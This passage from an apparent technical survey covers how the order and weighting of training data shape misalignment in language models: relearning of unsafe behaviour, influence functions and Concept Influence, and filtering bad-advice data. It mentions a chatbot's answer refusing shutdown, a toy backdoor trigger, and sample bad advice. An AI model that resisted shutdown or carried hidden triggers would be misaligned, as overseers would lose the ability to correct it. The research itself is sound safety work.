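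Pretraining lasted 800 epochs. In one condition, misaligned sentences made up 40% of the data throughout. In another, their share rose from 5% to 80%, with the same total exposure. The team then fine-tuned all the models on clean data for 200 epochs. They trained 20 seeds per condition and tested each model by letting it write 500 sentences freely and by giving it 250 prompts that each triggered one rule.

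After fine-tuning, the free sentences almost never broke a rule in either condition. On the targeted prompts, models that had seen the misaligned data mostly late were significantly less likely to break the rules than models that had seen it at a constant 40%, although both groups had broken them at similar rates before fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, models whose share of misaligned training data had risen from 5% to 80% did about as well as control models with a constant 5%. Controls with the reverse order, from 80% down to 5%, did as badly as those with a constant 80%, although they had looked better than the rising-share models just before fine-tuning. The advantage of training on clean data first also held with up to 40 rules and with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of layers.

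This is probably because early data shape the parts of the network that settle first. Attention in the first layer stabilized earlier than in later layers. In models that began with mostly clean data, this first-layer attention focused more strongly on the word that triggers a rule, such as the name Alice. When Bruijns and colleagues blocked attention to that word, rule-breaking rose more in these models than in the ones with a constant 40%.

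A second experiment connects training order to off-target shifts. Two-layer transformers learned to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. In one condition the mix of tasks moved gradually from 90:10 to 50:50, and in the other it stayed at 50:50. Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks. Models that had learned the tasks one after the other rarely refused the wrong task, while models that had learned them together often refused it early in fine-tuning.

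The models that learned the tasks together used the same attention layer for both, so changing one task disturbed the other. Disabling that layer cut their accuracy to 52% on copying the first letter and 43% on copying the last. In the models that learned the tasks one after the other, disabling it cut accuracy on the first task to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 99%. But only 22 of the 100 models trained on the even mix learned both tasks well enough to include, compared with all 100 of the others. The link between separate circuits and fewer wrong refusals was also much weaker in four-layer models (a correlation of −0.21) than in two-layer models (−0.70).

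These models are tiny, and the rule experiment repeated the same 1,200 sentences hundreds of times. It also varied pretraining, when the network's structure is still forming. Reordering examples within a short fine-tuning run may have a much smaller effect of this kind, because the structure has already formed.

### Training a behavior in, out and in again

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) changed the order of training within fine-tuning, using models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a behavior in, trained it out with opposite examples, then trained it in again. The behaviors were safe answers to harmful requests, emergent misalignment from bad advice, and positive or negative movie reviews. Each stage used 8,192 examples at a constant learning rate, with no weight decay.

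The first stage lasted between 128 and 1,024 steps. To make the comparison fair, the third stage always started from a checkpoint where the behavior had returned to its original rate, within 0.5 percentage points for safety and reviews and 3 points for misalignment. Every behavior came back faster when the first stage had been longer, including emergent misalignment, which reappeared within a few steps of renewed training on bad advice.

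Huang and colleagues also measured the probability that the reversed models assigned to the responses from the first stage. The table gives the log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged here over three seeds. Values closer to zero mean the responses were more likely.

| First-stage responses | No first stage | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.11 | −1.07 | −1.04 |
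| Bad advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.19 | −2.10 | −2.14 |
| Positive reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −2.86 |
| Negative reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.91 | −2.91 | −2.90 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, the model refused no more often than before, but it still assigned each token of the safe answers a probability about 40% higher. Some of this increase could come from familiarity with the style of the safe answers, since another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote them all. Most of the increase came in the first 128 steps, and for bad advice it did not rise steadily after that. A control trained equally long on neutral text in the same style would help separate style from disposition.

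The reversal was fast no matter how long the first stage lasted, and even faster when the safety data were narrow. Models trained on a single fixed refusal lost their safety sooner than models trained on varied refusals, even when the second stage used only ordinary instructions. Heavily upweighting a few refusals also narrows the data, so it might produce safety behavior that is easier to undo.

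### Why simple decay predicts neither result

The one-parameter model is roughly right that current behavior follows the latest data. In Bruijns and colleagues' experiment, freely written sentences followed the current data mix throughout pretraining, and in Huang and colleagues' runs, the newest stage soon determined behavior. But the model also predicts that 200 epochs of clean data would erase any effect of the order of the earlier data. And because $\theta$ is its only state, it predicts that a stage repeated after $\theta$ returns to its starting value will run exactly as it did the first time.

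A language model can return to the same behavior with different parameters. A simplified case of Huang and colleagues' theory shows why this changes the speed of relearning. Let $S$ be the probability of refusing. Let $q^+$ be the model's distribution over first words when it refuses and $q^-$ the distribution when it doesn't. If each word's score can change independently, one step toward a target distribution $p$, from current predictions $\pi$, changes $S$ by

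$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\,(q^+ - q^-)\cdot(p-\pi)$$

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 10% of the time, "Unfortunately" 40% of the time and "Sure" 50% of the time. The first two lead to refusals, so the refusal rate is 50%. After training on "Sorry" and then on "Sure", the probabilities might be 40%, 10% and 50%, which leaves the refusal rate unchanged. But one more step on "Sorry" raises it by $0.09\eta$ in the original model and by $0.24\eta$ in the retrained one, because training on "Sure" made both refusals less likely without restoring the original balance between them.

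Explaining the pretraining result requires a different addition to the simple model, because the early pretraining data changed which internal features later training could use. In the first-order formula, order can therefore change the gradients, and thus the overlap between behaviors, as well as how long each update lasts.

Equal misalignment rates at the end of training are therefore weak evidence that two models trained with different example weights or orders have the same disposition. Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behavior alone. In the artificial language, targeted prompts revealed differences that free writing missed, much as hostile system prompts did for Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models. A more demanding test is to fine-tune copies of both models on a few batches of the old bad data and compare how quickly the misaligned behavior returns.

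## Estimating what a change in one example's weight would do

The most reliable way to measure the effect of an example's weight is to change the weight, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 6,000 would take 6,000 training runs, and several times as many to average out variation between random seeds. An influence score estimates each example's effect from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this method into deep learning from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s.

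### Deriving the influence function

Suppose training with equal weights has reached the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over $N$ examples. Now put a little extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $i$, so that the loss becomes $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$. This gives the example a weight of $w_i = 1 + N\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = -1/N$ deletes it and $\epsilon = 1/N$ doubles its weight. (Dividing by the total weight, as in the weighted loss defined earlier, doesn't move the minimum.)

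At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how steeply the loss curves upward in each direction. Solving for $d\theta/d\epsilon$ and applying the chain rule to a measured behavior $f$ gives the influence function:

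$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

A positive score predicts that upweighting example $i$ raises $f$ and that downweighting it lowers $f$. The predicted change is $\epsilon\,\mathcal{I}_f(i)$.

Other papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang take $f$ to be the loss on a test example, so a positive score means the training example makes the prediction worse. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, reverse the sign, so a positive score means the example supports the prediction. Anyone who confuses the two conventions when deleting examples will delete the wrong ones.

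This formula has $H^{-1}$ where the earlier one-step formula had the learning rate and the weight. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving in some direction would sharply raise the loss on those examples, the parameters move little in that direction. With a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same gradient moves the parameters 100 times as far in the flatter direction.

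### An example with four numbers

In a simple example, the training data are the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the model is a single number $\theta$. If the loss on each number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 1. At $\theta = 1$, the gradient of the loss on the last number is $1 - 4 = -3$. The Hessian is 1, and if the measured behavior is $\theta$ itself, $\nabla f$ is also 1. The influence of the last number is therefore $-1 \times 1 \times (-3) = 3$.

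Deleting the 4 means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/4$. The predicted change is $-0.75$, which would move the mean from 1 to 0.25, but the mean of the remaining numbers is 0. The exact solution shows where the error comes from:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = 1 + \frac{3\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

The influence function extends the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ in a straight line, which leaves out the effect of the denominator $1+\epsilon$, the curvature of the reweighted loss. Deleting the 4 removes a quarter of the curvature, so $\theta$ moves further than predicted. Upweighting the 4 adds curvature, so $\theta$ moves less than predicted.

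| Weight of the 4 | Predicted mean | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.923 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 3.08 |

The estimate is very accurate for a small change, but for a weight of 10 it predicts an impossible mean, larger than any of the numbers. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a correction that recomputes the curvature after the deletion. The correction is exact for squared loss (here, $-0.75/0.75 = -1$), but it requires inverting a new matrix for every deletion.

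In a dataset of thousands of examples, the curvature error from deleting one is tiny, but it matters when a developer deletes many at once. For a mean, the predicted effect of deleting a fifth of the data is 80% of the real effect. In a neural network, the gradients also change as the parameters move, so the error can be larger, and the predicted effect can be too large or too small.

### The steps for a language model

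Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the behavior $f$, they used the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt, such as a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. The method requires an $f$ that changes smoothly with the parameters, so a count of a judge's verdicts would not work.

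A disposition needs a broader measure, so Paulo and colleagues used their misaligned model's answers to the test questions and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its judge score was above or below the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore count with opposite signs, which cancels out whatever they have in common, such as being written in English.

After computing $\nabla f$, researchers have to account for the curvature, which the Hessian describes. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a large model it is too big to store or invert. Researchers usually replace it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, a related matrix that never has negative curvature. They also apply damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that nearly flat directions don't produce enormous scores.

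EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes $G$ manageable. It starts by ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradients $s$ at its outputs. Treating the two as independent gives

$$G_{layer} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[s s^\top]$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of about 280 trillion entries with two matrices that have about 34 million entries between them. The method up to this point is K-FAC. EK-FAC keeps the directions that the two small matrices identify, but measures the curvature along each direction separately.

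The last step is to compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ once, take its dot product with the gradient of each training example, and rank the examples by the result. Computing those gradients takes about as much compute as one more epoch for a fine-tuning dataset, but it would take about as much as pretraining for a pretraining corpus, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of their corpus.

Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix takes less computation but ignores curvature. The score is then the gradient overlap from the one-step formula, usually called gradient similarity. Many researchers also divide by the lengths of the gradients so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

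Dropping the curvature makes influence estimates less accurate in pretraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or support a particular fact. They checked whether influence scores could find those sentences. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest of the three approximations they tested. The difference seems smaller in fine-tuning, since Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC selected data only slightly better than gradient similarity did.

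On the scale Grosse and colleagues use, an influence score of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. They scanned sequences for eight prompts in the 52-billion-parameter model and found none that scored that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. The answers therefore seem to come from many examples, some of which matter far more than others.

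### Models that have not converged

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Fine-tuning usually stops earlier, and a large model has many minima that fit the data about equally well. Koh and Liang tested a small image network that had not converged and still found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of deleting single examples. But they retrained from the trained parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

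Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why influence scores often fail to match retraining from scratch. The errors from using a straight line and an approximate inverse were comparatively small. Most of the mismatch came from three other sources:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
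- Retraining a model that hasn't converged partly measures the effect of training for longer.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a good answer to a different question. Starting from the current parameters $\theta^s$, they estimate the result of minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j D_j(\theta, \theta^s) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$$

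where $D_j$ measures how far the model's predictions on example $j$ have moved. This asks what more weight on example $i$ would do if the model's other predictions stayed as close as possible to what they are now. The problem is well defined even for an unfinished model, and it leads to the same formula with $G + \lambda I$ in place of $H$. Susceptibilities avoid relying on a single minimum in another way, by averaging over models near the trained one.

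This reply defends the mathematics but only partly helps a developer, who will usually retrain from the original model. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of new circuits. If changing the example weights alters which features a model learns early on, a score computed at the end of training cannot account for that.

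### Interactions between examples

Influence scores are additive, so the predicted effect of deleting a group of examples is the sum of the predicted effects of deleting each one. Real effects are often not additive, because if a model can learn the same thing from either of two examples, deleting one may change very little while deleting both changes a lot.

Koh and colleagues expected this to be a serious problem and were surprised by how well the scores did. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups of examples from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They chose many groups of similar examples to try to make the estimates fail. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the scores usually underestimated the size of the effect.

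A good ranking is enough for choosing which examples to delete, even if the predicted sizes are wrong. But Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the relationship between predicted and actual effects breaks down, and regularized logistic regression has a single minimum, unlike a language model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting or upweighting the selected examples often failed to move the behavior of four language models in the predicted direction. The good results for logistic regression therefore can't replace tests in which researchers change a language model's training data based on the scores and retrain it.

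### Surface similarity

Influence scores can also favor examples that only share words with the test answer. When Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of the chatbot's refusal to be shut down, the top 20 sequences for an 810-million-parameter model shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the top sequence was a science fiction passage in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

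Larger models gave more meaningful results, but their scores were still sensitive to wording. Training sequences had almost no influence when the phrases related to the prompt came after those related to the answer.

An example that looks irrelevant may still have contributed. When Sindlinger and colleagues used influence scores to look for the sources of facts such as the capital of France, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the country and the city, while 66% mentioned just one. They consider this partly reasonable, because frequent mentions of a city can make it a more likely answer. Similarly, "the boy hurt his knee" can help with "the boy hurt himself", since it links the boy to a matching pronoun. Still, ordinary keyword search found the sentences with matching reflexive pronouns perfectly, while influence scores found them at most 30% of the time.

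### Concept Influence

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the surface similarity comes from choosing a particular answer as the behavior. If a sycophantic answer mentions taxes, its gradient reflects taxes as well as sycophancy. They therefore replace the answer with a persona direction, a direction in the model's activations that tracks a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, researchers can extract such a direction automatically from a description of the trait by subtracting the model's average activations without the trait from its average activations with it.

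Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activations at one layer for a test input $x$, and let $v$ be the persona direction. Concept Influence measures how strongly the activations point along $v$, and otherwise uses the ordinary influence function:

$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x;\theta), \qquad \mathcal{I}_v(i) = -\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

The test input still matters, because the activations depend on it. Kowal and colleagues took the five answers from the fine-tuned model that a judge had rated as showing the trait most strongly, and averaged their gradients. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, using only the attention layers.

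Kowal and colleagues then simplify this score until it no longer needs any gradients. Their first step is to replace $H$ with the identity matrix. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the layer's activations respond to the parameters, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. By the chain rule, the score becomes

$$-\nabla f_v \cdot \nabla \ell_i = -v^\top J_{test}\,J_i^\top\,g_i = -v^\top M g_i$$

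The matrix $M = J_{test} J_i^\top$ describes how much a parameter update that changes the activations on the training example also changes them on the test input. Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix leaves $-v \cdot g_i$, which is large when lowering the loss on the training example moves the activations on that example toward the trait.

Next, they replace $-g_i$ with the difference between the activations on the training response $y_i$ and on the model's own response $y'_i$ to the same prompt. This gives the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed in their work on persona directions:

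$$v \cdot \big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y'_i)\big]$$

Without the model's own response, the score is a plain activation score, $v \cdot a(x_i, y_i)$, which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter. It can rank an example highly for a trait the model already shows, even if training on that example would add little of the trait. For example, if a training response scores 5 on sycophancy and the model's own answer would score 4.8, training on that response should change little. Training on a response that scores 3 where the model's answer would score 0 should change more, but Vector Filter ranks that response lower.

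Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but the connection is fairly loose. They assume that the activation difference is proportional to the gradient but don't derive this. Setting $M$ to the identity also discards the overlap between the training example and the test question.

In return, the simpler scores are much faster. Kowal and colleagues timed all the methods on 1,000 examples:

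| Method | Time (seconds) | What it needs for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 | A gradient |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | A gradient |
| Projection difference | 142 | Activations on two responses, one of which the model has to write |
| Vector Filter | 57 | Activations on the training response |

The times for the gradient methods don't include computing the inverse curvature, so the real difference is larger. Projection difference and Vector Filter also work on the original model, so a developer can screen the data before any fine-tuning.

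### Retraining tests of Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on datasets of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and math solutions with mistakes. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for one epoch, ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones and trained again. A judge then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

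Every method found examples whose removal changed the trait. For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on all of them. On insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected examples.

The results for sycophancy in Qwen were less one-sided. Concept Influence and projection difference both beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset, but projection difference was the best method for opinions and medical advice. This may be because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, which makes subtracting the model's own response more useful. On Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods based on a persona direction, and Vector Filter did well despite its simplicity.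 Insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so there was little to remove.

The fast methods had more trouble when the training data didn't resemble the trait. On the math mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than the gradient methods. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so the activations it produces may barely point along the persona direction, even if training on it makes the model more evil elsewhere. Discarding $M$ should reduce accuracy most in cases like this.

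Because half of each dataset was harmless, a method could do well in these tests by separating harmless examples from harmful ones. Ranking examples that are all harmful is harder, and Paulo and colleagues test that directly with their bad-advice data. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated only moderately, at 0.37 to 0.45, on three of the four datasets. Since quite different rankings can produce useful filters, a successful retraining test doesn't show that a method has estimated each example's effect correctly.

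Kowal and colleagues also grouped the training examples by the sparse-autoencoder features they activate, to see what each method was picking up. One test answer gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks and speech laws in passing. For this answer, ordinary influence functions gave the most weight to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence favored groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups also changed the evil score more when they were selected using Concept Influence. This result is stronger evidence for the surface-similarity explanation than the group labels alone.

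The direction can represent a trait that no one has named in advance. In a toy experiment, a 33-million-parameter model learned to write hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Kowal and colleagues looked for internal features that were new after this training, without using knowledge of the trigger. Ranking examples by Concept Influence toward the best set of features identified the responsible ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. Such an obvious trigger is probably much easier to trace than a subtle change in values.

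The most realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the benchmark score to 67, but the evil score rose only to 0.8. This smaller rise may be partly due to training on less data, since the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data. All of these evil scores are also very low on a scale of 100, so the test is better evidence of how little data the model needed than of how well the method removes a strong disposition.

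## Removing or keeping the most influential harmful examples

Paulo and colleagues, at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, tested whether influence scores can rank harmful examples against each other. They used three of the bad-advice datasets that Wang and colleagues built at OpenAI, covering car maintenance, careers and education. Every response in these datasets is wrong or unsafe, so existing work would have put them all in one category.

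### Deleting a fifth of the data

The team fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with LoRA for one epoch on 5,900 examples from one dataset. They scored how much each example contributed to misaligned answers on the test questions, deleted a fifth of the examples, and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the judge rated over 95% of the model's answers as aligned. The table shows the results for career advice.

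| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth that WildGuard rates most harmful | about 45% |
| The fifth that WildGuard rates least harmful | about 47% |

The choice of which fifth of the examples to remove made a difference of about 15 percentage points, so the examples did not all contribute equally. The other two datasets showed a similar pattern. Removing the least influential fifth made the model worse, even though it shortened training, because each remaining example's share of the total weight rose by 25%.

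Deleting the worst fifth of the examples still left a rate of about 40%, which is less encouraging for a developer who wants to fix a harmful dataset. The remaining examples probably have much the same effect as the deleted ones.

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It labeled all the bad advice as unsafe, so the team ranked the examples by its confidence. Selecting examples by that ranking had little effect on the misalignment rate. Ranking by training loss or response length worked little better, which suggests that loss-based weights would not have identified the examples that mattered most here.

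On an equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence scores computed with EK-FAC. But removing the top fifth of examples by influence left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though WildGuard's contained more bad examples. When a developer can remove only some of the bad data, finding the examples with the largest effect can matter more than classifying every example correctly.

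### Training on a small part of the data

Paulo and colleagues also trained only on selected examples. A random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. The most influential 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%. The least influential 5% still produced about 20%, so even examples with low influence scores are harmful.

Training on only 1% of the data had little effect. This is weak evidence about the examples themselves, because 59 examples fill only four batches, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first ten. When the team repeated the examples to match the usual number of steps, so that the model saw each one about 100 times, the most influential 1% recovered most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% caused almost none.

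The influence scores were informative across the whole dataset, not only for a few unusual examples at each end of the ranking. The team sorted the data by influence, cut it into ten equal parts and trained a separate set of models on each. The misalignment rate generally fell from the most influential part to the least influential, although not at every step. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20.

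Part of the difference comes from how well the models learned to give bad career advice. Models trained on the full dataset gave bad advice on about 95% of held-out career questions, compared with slightly under 80% for those trained on the least influential fifth. A model that has learned the narrow behavior less thoroughly will probably also generalize it less. Comparing checkpoints that give equally bad career advice would show whether some examples also cause broader generalization.

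### Disagreement between models

The team repeated the filtering on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad advice made all of them misaligned, and removing the most influential fifth of the examples always left a lower rate of misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. But the influence of an example often differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference between models.

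Scores from one model helped filter data for another, but usually less than the second model's own scores did. Scores from a model in the same family were not consistently better than scores from other models. This makes it risky to save money by scoring the data with a small model and training a large one on the filtered data. These results also fit the first-order formula, in which an example's effect depends on the model's gradients as well as on the text.

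### What makes an example influential?

Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. The team says it has no convincing explanation.

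One of the most influential responses tells a person returning to work after three years away to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but something a well-meaning assistant could plausibly give.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice tended to cause slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The results may differ because the two studies scored answers differently. Models trained on obviously wrong advice give more absurd or satirical answers, which Wang and colleagues' judge treated as incoherent rather than misaligned. Paulo and colleagues' judge scored only alignment, so it could count a cartoonishly bad answer as fully misaligned.

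### How much harmful data is too much?

Harmful examples usually make up only part of a real dataset. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared at a much lower share of harmful examples for health advice than for code. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also varied the share, training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law. They found a noticeable loss of alignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none for code. But they contradict these results in their conclusion, where they write that safety drops dramatically with just 10% wrong data. They also tested each model at temperature 0, where it gives its most likely answer, so rare harmful answers could easily have gone unnoticed. The paper is therefore weak evidence for any particular threshold.

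There may not be a single threshold, because the share of harmful data also affects where misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers as Python strings, which resembles the format of the code examples.

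| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% multiplied its ratio to conversation by 36 but hardly changed GPT-4o's rate in this format. We would expect this if the model can tell the two kinds of data apart and fit both without a compromise. Adding harmless conversations teaches the model to behave well in conversations, but it doesn't necessarily change what it learned from the code.

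The same thing happened when the harmful and harmless examples looked alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

A larger share of harmful data didn't always produce more misaligned answers to a given question. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish in the Python format, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point didn't overlap. A developer therefore can't assume that halving the weight of harmful examples will make every kind of harmful answer less common.

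### Tasks, topics and prompts

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* looks at which questions misalignment spreads to. The researchers built a dataset with three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers from one topic-task combination and tested it on all twelve.

Misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine would probably also tutor badly in finance, but would be less likely to write harmful summaries. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. In the bad-advice experiments, a test that consists mostly of requests for advice will therefore show more misalignment than one with a wider range of tasks.

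Some prompts also leave more room for a harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment has many plausible bad answers, while a request to summarize a passage about math has few. The researchers had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, based on the prompt alone, and prompts with more room led to more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. An earlier version of the study, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, calls all of this "data-mediated transfer", meaning that the structure of the data affects how far a harmful example's effect spreads.

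The team's finding that misalignment spreads further for well-learned tasks rests on only six artificial tasks. Each task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily called one of them misaligned. The trend was weaker after they adjusted for how strongly the model had changed in the training domain.

Pretraining mattered mainly for the hardest task. When the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, their later spread to other domains rose from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. The same fine-tuning example can affect a model differently depending on its pretraining data. The "misaligned" answers have no moral content, so the experiment concerns generalization rather than values.

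Fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can make a model misaligned if a misaligned model wrote them. Llama 3.1 8B's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to an average of 57.6% after fine-tuning on answers that misaligned copies of it gave to general questions, even though visibly harmful answers had been removed. With answers to math problems, the rate rose only to 25.6%, although there were more than six times as many examples. A filter that checks each response for harm would have let all of this data through.

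### Where the persona features come from

To find where persona features come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly each one activated each of 23 features that cause misalignment.

The features for villains and domination responded to a few topics, including fan pages about fictional characters and first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features responded to mocking or cynical writing on almost any subject, often blogs and opinion pieces about politics. A developer who removed only violent or otherwise harmful documents from pretraining would probably miss much of this material.

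The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 pages that most strongly activated one of its features. This strengthened 21 of the 23 features but did not make the models reliably misaligned. For three of the features, they also turned pages into conversations by adding a matching question and cleaning up the text. Training on these conversations produced a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

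When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 and 10.8% in Gemma 2, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. The content of the pages accounted for part of this, since conversations based on random pages produced a rate of 4.0% in Gemma 3 at the same learning rate. The form of a response therefore matters as well as its subject, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the style of AI-written text. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning connects an existing character to the assistant's role, which a web page alone does poorly.

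None of this shows that the pages created the features. Vetter and colleagues searched a different collection of web text because the models' pretraining data are not public. Testing the cause directly would require pretraining again with such documents added or removed.

### Misalignment from harmless data

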